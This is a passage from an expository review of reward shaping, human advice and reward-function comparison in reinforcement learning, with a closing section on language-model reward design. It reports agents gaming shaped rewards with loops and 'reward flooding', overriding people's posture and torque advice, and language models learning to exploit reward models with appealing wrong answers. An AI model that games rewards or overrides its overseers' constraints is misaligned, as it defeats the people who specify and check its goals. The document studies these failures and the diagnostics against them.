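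Suppose a person wrongly approves of stepping left from B, with C = 0.8. Based on this advice alone, the agent would step left 80% of the time. If its own experience makes it 90% sure that it should go to the goal, multiplying the probabilities from experience and advice gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for left and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the goal, so it goes to the goal 69% of the time. Once it is 99% sure, it goes to the goal 96% of the time. The advice loses influence as the agent learns, without a schedule for reducing it.

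This works for occasional mistakes, but the formula treats every label as independent evidence. Someone who has misunderstood the task will repeat the same mistake, and ten repetitions shift the odds towards stepping left by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A simulated teacher let them control how often feedback came and how often it was correct. The scores below are gains over learning without feedback, relative to the maximum possible reward, so a negative score means that feedback did harm:

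| Feedback | Pac-Man, reward shaping | Pac-Man, Advise | Frogger, reward shaping | Frogger, Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, always correct | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| On every action, 55% correct | −0.47 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| On 10% of actions, always correct | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| On 50% of actions, 80% correct | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Advise scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, though some differences were within the margin of error. The rival method, reward shaping, added feedback directly to the task reward instead of using a potential, which caused the usual problem of loops. In Frogger, feedback rewards above 1 trapped the agent, so the researchers kept them at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent shuttled between neighbouring squares until the ghost approached. Advise also had an advantage because it was given the true value of C, while reward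 shaping kept settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback.

An estimate of 0.55 removed most of the gain when the true C was 0.8. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

Tests with simulated teachers don't measure how frustrating an agent is to train. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) had people train both an Advise agent and one that obeys instructions. The second agent follows each instruction for a while and remembers it for the states where it applied, until a newer instruction replaces it. It earned more reward and frustrated its trainers less. A trainer can correct a mistake with one new instruction, whereas Advise needs enough new labels to outweigh the old ones.

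### Directing the agent before it acts

In *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2018), Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues also multiply the agent's action probabilities by the person's, but they train the agent on the product. They tested this in a five-room grid of 29 by 27 squares, with a reward of 100 in the far corner. A simulated person either told the agent which door to take or gave it a penalty of 5 after a wrong choice.

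With about 1,000 interventions over 1,000 episodes, the penalties made no significant difference early on and helped slightly by the end. The instructions improved returns from the start. In a second test, 700 instructions led to a slightly better policy than 10,000 penalties. The comparison slightly favors instructions, because an instruction identifies the right choice among five while a penalty rules out only one.

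The agent can learn to ignore a wrong suggestion. If the person puts 99% on the wrong action and 1% on the right one, the agent can lower its own probability for the wrong action to 0, which makes the product of the two probabilities 0. An agent that always explores 0.1% of the time would still take the wrong action about 9% of the time. The agent must follow a binding order, so it can only learn to avoid the places where the person gives bad orders.

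The main argument for shaping is that it needs access only to the reward, while these methods need access to the agent's choice of action, and overriding that choice can break the learning algorithm. Plisnier and colleagues report that PPO diverged when orders overrode even a few of its actions, so they built the advice into the policy network. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019), in *The Actor-Advisor*, also show that the policy gets no training signal in states where orders are binding, so the agent is no better prepared there when the person leaves. But they point out that a reward comes too late to prevent a bad action, which may be enough reason to override the actions of a robot near the edge of a table.

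### Advice that is harmless until combined

Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, used a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a kangaroo climbs ladders to reach its baby. They advised the agent to go up whenever it was on a ladder, and raised the estimated value of that action. The agent began climbing down ladders so it could climb back up.

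They then compared the agents' behaviour with rules for good play that GPT-5 had written. In the version without enemies, agents followed all three rules whether they had no help, a shaping reward, or fixed advice. Agents given both shaping and fixed advice followed two of the three. In a harder version with a monkey, no agent in any of these setups followed more than a quarter of the rules.

Asking for advice worked better. When an agent could ask up to three questions about the states where it was least certain, it followed three of the four rules. It followed all four when the expert also said which features of the situation mattered.

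A difference of one rule out of three is small, and the rule score may not measure harm well, because fixed advice alone got a perfect score even though the researchers blame such advice for the ladder loop.

### Advice from someone who isn't sure

Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, reduce the effect of advice as the adviser's uncertainty, u, increases. Their agent had to cross a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, a fifth of them holes, and received a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. Before training, the adviser scored some of the squares from −2 to 2. The scores changed the agent's initial action probabilities but not its reward. Giving a square the lowest score reduces the probability of stepping there from 25% to 16% at u = 0.5, and to 0 at u = 0.

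Without advice, the agent reached the goal about 698 times in 10,000 episodes. With advice, it did so this often, averaged over 30 runs:

| Uncertainty | Advice on 10% of squares | Advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

From 0.6 upwards, the gain over no advice was not statistically significant.

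The adviser was one of the researchers and could see the whole map, so these results show only how hedging weakens good advice. They don't show the harm that wrong advice can do. For example, if an adviser were wrongly certain that the only safe passage was a hole, the agent would never try that passage.

### Diagnosing a bad reward from its symptoms

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions and studied how they failed. The most damaging failures included "reward flooding", in which small rewards for every step outweigh the reward for completing the task. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The language model's function gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward, so the agent walked in circles, collecting a high total reward, and succeeded in about 5% of episodes. Other functions failed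 because the language model misunderstood the environment, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stood for actions. A few offered bonuses too small to matter.

The researchers built alarms for these symptoms. One goes off if, after a trial of 500 episodes, the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. The language model then gets a warning and rewrites the function. On the key-and-door task, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping, 58.3% with the first function and 97.6% after up to three revisions. On a task with lava to avoid, agents did best without shaping, succeeding 64.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% with the first function and 54.4% after revision.

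The alarms probably account for only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues removed the specific warnings but kept a general list of common mistakes in the prompt, success on the key-and-door task was still 87.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. On another task, KeyCorridor, switching off the high-reward alarm raised success from 71% to 100%, though each version was run only three times. The alarm can also go off when learning is on track, because an agent that has learned to fetch a key but not yet to use it can earn plenty of shaping reward with little success.

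### A test procedure

A designer can separate most of these problems with six checks:

1. Score the agent on task reward only, with the person's feedback switched off.
2. Train the same agent without advice, using the same settings and several random seeds. Without this run, the designer of the lava task would have seen the revisions improve success and missed that the advice was still doing harm.
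3. Train it with the advice reversed, and with random advice of the same size and frequency.
4. Log the task reward and the shaping reward separately.
5. Search for profitable loops.
6. If the program learns a weight for the advice, watch its sign.

The third check helps to identify what is wrong, as in Hu and colleagues' tests of BiPaRS with harmful advice:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
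| The real advice does best and the reversed advice worst | The advice points the right way |
| The reversed advice does best | The advice points the wrong way |
| Real, reversed and random advice all beat no advice | The agent gains from extra exploration, not from what the person said |
| Real and reversed advice both do much worse than no advice | The scale or form of the reward is wrong |
| Nothing makes a difference | The advice is too rare or too weak |

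In the corridor, for example, a reward of 0.5 for entering either A or B makes the agent circle, so reversing the advice would show that its direction isn't the problem. The method may also be at fault. On Behboudian and colleagues' small grid, the corrected algorithm used good advice in a way that slowed the agent down.

The logs from the fourth check can also expose programming errors. If the shaping is potential-based and every final state has a potential of 0, the discounted shaping rewards in a completed episode must add up to minus the potential of the starting state. Any other total indicates an error, such as mixing old and new potentials.

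A designer can find loops by looking for states that the agent visits more than once in an episode and adding up the discounted shaped reward between visits. If a lap takes k steps and returns L, repeating it forever returns L/(1 − γᵏ). The loop is profitable if this is more than the agent would get by finishing the task, as it was in the corridor with a reward of 0.5 for entering B. This calculation is worth doing even if the agent hasn't started circling, because it may not have found the loop yet.

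The trial runs also have to be long enough. On KeyCorridor, Wang and colleagues' method reached an average success rate of 40% when it evaluated each reward function after 500 episodes and 100% when it did so after 800, again with three runs of each.

A learned weight that settles below 0 suggests the opposite of the advice is more useful. If the weight is positive in some parts of the task and negative in others, the person is probably right about only some of the states.

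## Checking whether the agent followed the advice, and whether it should have

The designer can tell from a learned weight that the agent has rejected the advice, but the person who gave the advice usually sees only the result. If they told a robot to stand up straight and it then learns to walk well, they may conclude that their advice worked, even if the agent discarded it. Verma and colleagues worry about this most where the person's own safety is at stake. They call the task of telling people how far the agent followed their advice "advice-conformance verification".

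### Running the tournament again

The person's preference tree records what they asked for. Verma and colleagues build a second tree for the agent, which they can do at any point in training:

1. Take the same states, in the same opening pairs.
2. In each pair, the state with the higher shaped reward, R(s) + z(s)f(s), wins. BiPaRS supplies the weight z.
3. Continue until one state is left, and turn the results into a tree as before.
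4. Show the person both trees.

In the earlier example with four states, the person preferred s1 to s2, s3 to s4, and s1 to s3. Suppose the task reward is 1 in s2 and 0 elsewhere:

| State | Advice reward | Task reward | Shaped reward, z = 1 | Shaped reward, z = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| s2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| s3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |

With a weight of 1, every match ends as the person wanted and the trees are identical. With a weight of 0.2, s2 beats s1 and then wins the tournament. The outcome changes when z drops below 0.5.

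The published formula for step 2 compares scores from the person's own tree, but the surrounding text makes clear that Verma and colleagues meant to compare shaped rewards. Taken literally, the formula would reproduce the person's tree every time, because the winner of a match always has the higher score in that tree.

### The robot that would not stand straight

They tried the method on Humanoid, a simulated robot that earns its task reward by walking. In the first test, the advice reward was the task reward itself, so the advice was good by construction. BiPaRS learned nearly the same weight for every state, and the two trees matched.

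This test is nearly trivial. If f equals R and z is constant, the shaped reward is (1 + z)R, which ranks the states as R does for any z above −1. The trees would have matched even with a weight of 0, when the agent ignores the advice. A match therefore doesn't show whether the agent followed the advice or would have acted the same way without it.

In the second test, a person preferred the robot standing. The agent's tree ranked bent postures above straight ones, which showed that the agent had overridden this advice. The agent's final score was still close to optimal, so someone who looked only at the score could have believed that the advice had helped.

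Verma and colleagues then showed these two trees to 20 people, all of whom recognised that the trees represented different preferences. The researchers next told them that the first tree represented a preference for a straight posture and asked whether they believed the second represented a preference for a bent one. Seventeen (85%) said yes.

That question gave the answer away, so it doesn't show that people could have worked out the difference themselves. The first question was also easy, since anyone who assumed that two complicated diagrams mean different things would have got it right. The study also didn't compare the trees with a simpler explanation, such as the sentence "the agent gave your advice a negative weight", which might have worked as well.

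The trees don't measure how much the agent conformed, either. In the four-state example, a single reversed match put a new state at the top, which looks like a drastic change. A tournament among 16 states compares only 15 of the 120 possible pairs, so the agent could disagree with the person about many of the others without the tree showing it.

### A tree of rewards is not a record of behaviour

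The agent's tree describes the reward the agent trained on, which may rank steps quite differently from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the designer of the corridor uses potential-based shaping with Φ(B) = 3 and the other potentials at 0. The step from A to B then earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the step from B to the goal earns 1 − 3 = −2, so the step to B wins a tournament between the two. The best policy is still to walk to the goal, but someone reading the tree would think the agent had given up the task to visit B.

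This didn't affect the Humanoid experiment because BiPaRS doesn't use potentials, but it would mislead a designer who used preference trees with potential-based shaping. The opposite mistake is possible with any method. An agent may train on a reward that strongly favours standing straight and never learn to do it.

A more direct check is to count how often the trained robot stands straight and compare that with the count for a robot trained without advice. Only the difference can be attributed to the advice.

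### Distances that ignore shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, offer a way to compare reward functions without being fooled by potentials. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first rewrites each reward function in a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

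The average is over random actions A and random states S and S′. If a designer raises the potential of s, the reward for leaving s falls, but so does the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts that average from the reward, so the change cancels. A change to the potential of s′ also cancels.

In the corridor, with all nine pairs of states equally likely, the calculation gives:

| Step | Task reward | With Φ(B) = 3 | Standard form of both |
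|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 2.7 | 0.20 |
| B to A | 0 | −3 | −0.43 |
| B to the goal | 1 | −2 | 0.57 |

The step into the goal is back on top, and the two reward functions have become the same.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 if they are opposites. In the corridor, the potential gives a distance of 0, and a plain bonus of 0.5 for the step from A to B gives 0.23.

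A bonus of 0.2 is safe and one of 0.22 makes the agent circle, but their distances from the task reward are 0.10 and 0.11, so the distance doesn't show where circling starts. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much return an agent can lose by training on one reward function instead of the other, and the limit shrinks to zero as the distance does. For the bonus of 0.2, the limit is at least 47, although no policy in the corridor can fall short of the best return by more than 1.

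A designer can check conformance by measuring the EPIC distance between the advice reward and the shaped reward. With potential-based shaping, the shaped reward is exactly as far from the advice reward as the task reward was, because EPIC ignores the potential. So if the advice conflicts with the task, the designer knows before training that potential-based shaping will never make the agent adopt the advice as a goal.

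The distance can also reveal disagreements that don't yet show in behaviour. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who ranks three places A, B, C, and an agent that has learned the ranking A, C, B. The agent looks perfectly obedient as long as it can go to A. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite place.

### Later distances

EPIC's random pairs include steps that can't happen, such as jumping from A straight to the goal. If the reward is a neural network trained on people's choices, its predicted reward for such a step could be anything, because it wasn't trained on anything similar. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The paper's distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to average over steps that are possible or nearly so. In simulated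 navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did when the rewards were learned.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove another irrelevant difference. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability. Paying 1 in both places is worth the same to the agent as paying 2 in one and nothing in the other, but EPIC treats these as different rewards. STARC averages over the possible results of each action. For a reward R and some fixed policy, one version of its standard form is

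average of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the expected return under that policy. The STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that it limits the possible loss of return from below as well as above, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has no such guarantee when one measures the loss relative to the range of returns available.

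Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. But in a continuous task with a simulated arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a potential-shaped copy of it was about 0.90, when the true value is 0. The estimates still put five hand-written rewards in the right order, so they may be good enough for ranking, but a designer couldn't use them to confirm that two rewards are equivalent.

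STARC also has to estimate V, which can take nearly as much work as training an agent. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) avoid this step and address missing data instead. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most transitions are missing from the sample. To compensate, Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the standard form. When they used the resulting distance to guess which agent a reward had come from, it did better than the earlier distances.

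### Comparing whole trips

All these distances need a second reward function to compare with. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward function directly with a person's choices between trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent did. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient counts the pairs on which the person and the reward agree (P) and disagree (Q). Without ties, it is

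(P − Q)/(P + Q)

If the reward ranks 12 of 15 pairs the same way the person did, the coefficient is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient if the trajectories run forever from the same starting states.

For checking conformance, this seems better than a pair of trees because it gives a number and accounts for long-run consequences. Suppose the person in the corridor prefers going straight to the goal over circling forever. The potential Φ(B) = 0.5 preserves that preference, since going to the goal returns 0.9 and circling returns 0. The plain bonus of 0.5 for entering B reverses it, because circling then returns more. Comparing only A and B would not have revealed the problem, since both designs favour B.

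The coefficient also helps people write rewards. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon landing. All of them could see the returns for 15 pairs of clips, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The margins of error are wide because so few people took part, and the preferences came from a single expert, who was one of the researchers. Even with the coefficient, people changed the weights 44 times on average, so the researchers then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient.

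### When the person may be right

Once a check shows that the agent overrode the advice, someone still has to decide whether it should have. Verma and colleagues call the advice about standing "bad", but acknowledge that it may make sense to the person who gave it. Someone working beside a robot may care more about its posture than its speed.

The torque limit that BiPaRS learned to override is a clearer case. Hu and colleagues took it from *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), where its purpose was to make the robots' motors last longer. Overriding the limit was a success by Hu and colleagues' standard, but whoever pays for the motors could see it as a failure because they might have to replace them sooner.

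The task reward measures forward movement and barely reflects wear, so getting a higher reward by overriding the limit doesn't show that the limit was wrong. A better learning algorithm would only have made the agent override the limit more efficiently.

### Making the advice a constraint

Tessler and colleagues ask the agent to earn as much task reward as it can while keeping average torque at or below a limit, here 25% of the maximum. The agent trains on

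R − λ × torque

and the program adjusts the penalty λ more slowly than the policy. It raises λ while the average torque is above the limit and lowers it, never below 0, while the torque is under the limit.

BiPaRS also learns a weight on torque, but it changes the weight in whichever direction increases the task reward. Tessler and colleagues' method changes λ according to whether the robot is keeping to the limit, however much task reward is lost. Suppose a forceful action earns 1, a gentle one earns 0, and the limit allows the forceful action a quarter of the time. BiPaRS would learn to take the forceful action every time, while an agent that keeps to the limit can average at most 0.25 per step.

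The results show the cost of keeping to the limit on six simulated robots:

| Robot | Torque, no penalty | Task reward, no penalty | Torque, constrained | Task reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94.4 | 24.0% | 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 3,364.1 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,610.7 | 26.0% | 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617.1 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 2,989.5 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |
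| Ant | 36.7% | 1,313.1 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

Humanoid met the limit with almost no loss of task reward, while Hopper lost more than half of its task reward. Walker2d was already within the limit without any penalty, yet the constrained version used slightly more torque and lost over 80% of its reward. The limit can't explain that loss, so the training method must have caused it.

The main reason to use a constraint is that people can often state a limit when they can't state a weight. An engineer may know how much torque a motor can stand, but not how many points of walking reward a percentage point of torque is worth. Fixed penalties also transferred badly between robots. A λ of 0.1 left Humanoid over the limit, at 28.5%, but stopped HalfCheetah from making any progress.

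A constraint has drawbacks. The person has to express the advice as a measurable quantity with a threshold, which works better for torque than for "I'd rather it stood up straight". A limit on the average also allows short bursts of high torque. And λ rises only after the robot has broken the limit, so the method can't prevent violations during training. Three of the six robots were still slightly over the limit at the end of training.

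### Replacing or repairing the task reward

If the written reward was only a rough stand-in for what people wanted, the designer has less reason to protect it. The designer can drop it and train on a reward learned from people's choices, as Christiano and colleagues did. The agent then has no other goal that could lead it to override the person. But every error in the learned reward becomes part of the agent's goal, and the designer no longer has a task reward that could reveal the error. Learning the whole reward this way also takes many comparisons.

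Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward, R, and learn a correction, g, from a person's preferences. The agent trains on R + g, the same sum as in reward shaping. Shaping adds reward to help the agent do well on R, but g is meant to change which policy is best, because the person's preferences, not R, determine how good a policy is.

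Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Ask the person to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as a simple hand-written one.
3. Fit g to all the choices so far.
4. Add g to the original reward and start again.

Many corrections would fit the same choices in step 3, so the method is biased towards some of them. It keeps g close to 0 where the written reward already agrees with the person. Where they disagree, it tends to lower the reward for the rejected behaviour rather than raise it for the preferred one, because most known failures come from rewards that are too high somewhere. The method weakens these biases over the rounds in case that assumption is wrong.

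A small repair may be enough, as the corridor example shows. With a bonus of 0.5 for entering B, circling returns 2.63 and going to the goal returns 1.4, but the person says that going to the goal is better. Only circling includes the step from B back to A, so any g below −0.26 on that step makes circling return less than going to the goal.

On a set of tasks known for misleading rewards, the method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch, and it needed far fewer comparisons. One such reward, for average speed, leads a traffic controller to block a motorway on-ramp so that the cars already on the road keep moving fast. However, a program with access to the true reward judged the comparisons, so the answers had none of the misunderstandings a person might bring. *Residual Reward Models* uses the same kind of sum, and its starting reward can also come from a language model or from demonstrations.

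### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, take neither the written reward nor the person's latest comment as the final word. They treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Their assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that the designer truly values in the training environment:

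P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces there)

The number β sets how competent the designer is assumed to be. Bayes' rule then uses this assumption to give a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. She forgets about lava because there is none in her tests. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through any lava it meets. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests, so the robot can't tell from her choice whether she minds lava. It should consider both possibilities equally likely.

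Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and crossing lava adds either 0 or 6. The route through the lava takes 5 steps and the way round takes 9. The total penalty for the lava route is either 5 or 11, which averages 8, so a robot that plans for the average drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible case instead, so it compares 11 with 9 and goes round.

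In grid-world tests, robots that planned this way avoided lava far more often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava sensor and had to work from raw measurements. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a program that sorted terrain into known types, because the program sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest that it ask the designer instead. The method also requires solving a planning problem as part of its reasoning, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) no longer requires the true reward to have this form, but still requires it of the written reward.

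The same reasoning suggests a way to settle conflicts between a task reward and later advice. If the robot's posture made no difference in the designer's tests, the task reward is no evidence about posture, and the robot should probably follow the person's advice to keep its back straight. If the designer had watched bent and upright robots and still chose a reward that favours bending, overriding the advice is easier to defend. None of the weighting methods make this distinction, and they give the task reward full authority even in situations its designer never thought about.

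### Preference and correctness in language models

This question matters in practice when training language models, because developers want answers that are correct and that people like. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, distinguishes two sources of reward. A program can check whether a mathematical answer matches or whether code passes its tests. A reward model learned from people's preferences scores qualities that no program can check, such as general helpfulness.

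The guide recommends making a task checkable wherever possible. A checking program gives the same score every time and takes almost no compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation whose errors the language model can learn to exploit. But walking speed is a convenient task reward for a robot also because it is easy to check, and a developer who follows the rule too eagerly may end up training for what is easy to check instead of what they want.

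Developers who can check an agent's work still have to decide what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that they may also want to reward style, consistency or the length of an answer, and must decide how much weight to give each. For open-ended tasks, some developers now use rubrics, which split quality into separate criteria. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and the program combines the results into a single number. The reward then depends heavily on how well the model judges.

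Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) write in *G3PO* that preference and correctness are usually combined in a weighted sum, and that few researchers have asked whether another combination would make training more stable. With a weighted sum, a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one if the weight on preference is large enough. Suppose correctness is worth 1 and the weight on preference is w. A correct but clumsy answer with a preference score of 0.2 gets a total of 1 + 0.2w, while a wrong but charming one with a preference score of 0.9 gets 0.9w. The wrong answer scores higher once w is above about 1.43.

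A small weight only partly solves the problem. Many training algorithms generate several answers to the same question, then adjust each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's spread. Suppose two answers are both correct, their preference scores are 0.2 and 0.6, and w is 0.1. The rewards are 1.02 and 1.06, which become −1 and 1 after this adjustment. The adjusted rewards would be the same if w were 10. Whenever all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, the weight cancels and preference alone decides what the model learns. The model would then learn to give more appealing wrong answers to questions that are too hard for it.

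Pronesti and colleagues propose ranking answers by correctness first and using preference only to order answers that are equally correct. The preference score comes from a process reward model, which judges the steps of the reasoning. A wrong answer can't rank above a correct one, however high its preference score, so there is no need to set a weight for preference against correctness. They report consistent improvements over standard methods and methods designed for particular subjects. The ranking still relies on preference alone when every answer is wrong, and it can't place a clear but slightly flawed answer above a correct one that nobody can follow, even if the flawed answer would be more useful.

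*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses one language model to judge both kinds of task. The judge is trained by reinforcement learning on artificially generated judgements, and it performs better when trained on answers from the model it will score. Developers can specify its criteria in words, which is more flexible than using a formula, but nobody can read the balance between correctness and preference directly from the judge, as they could from the weight z.
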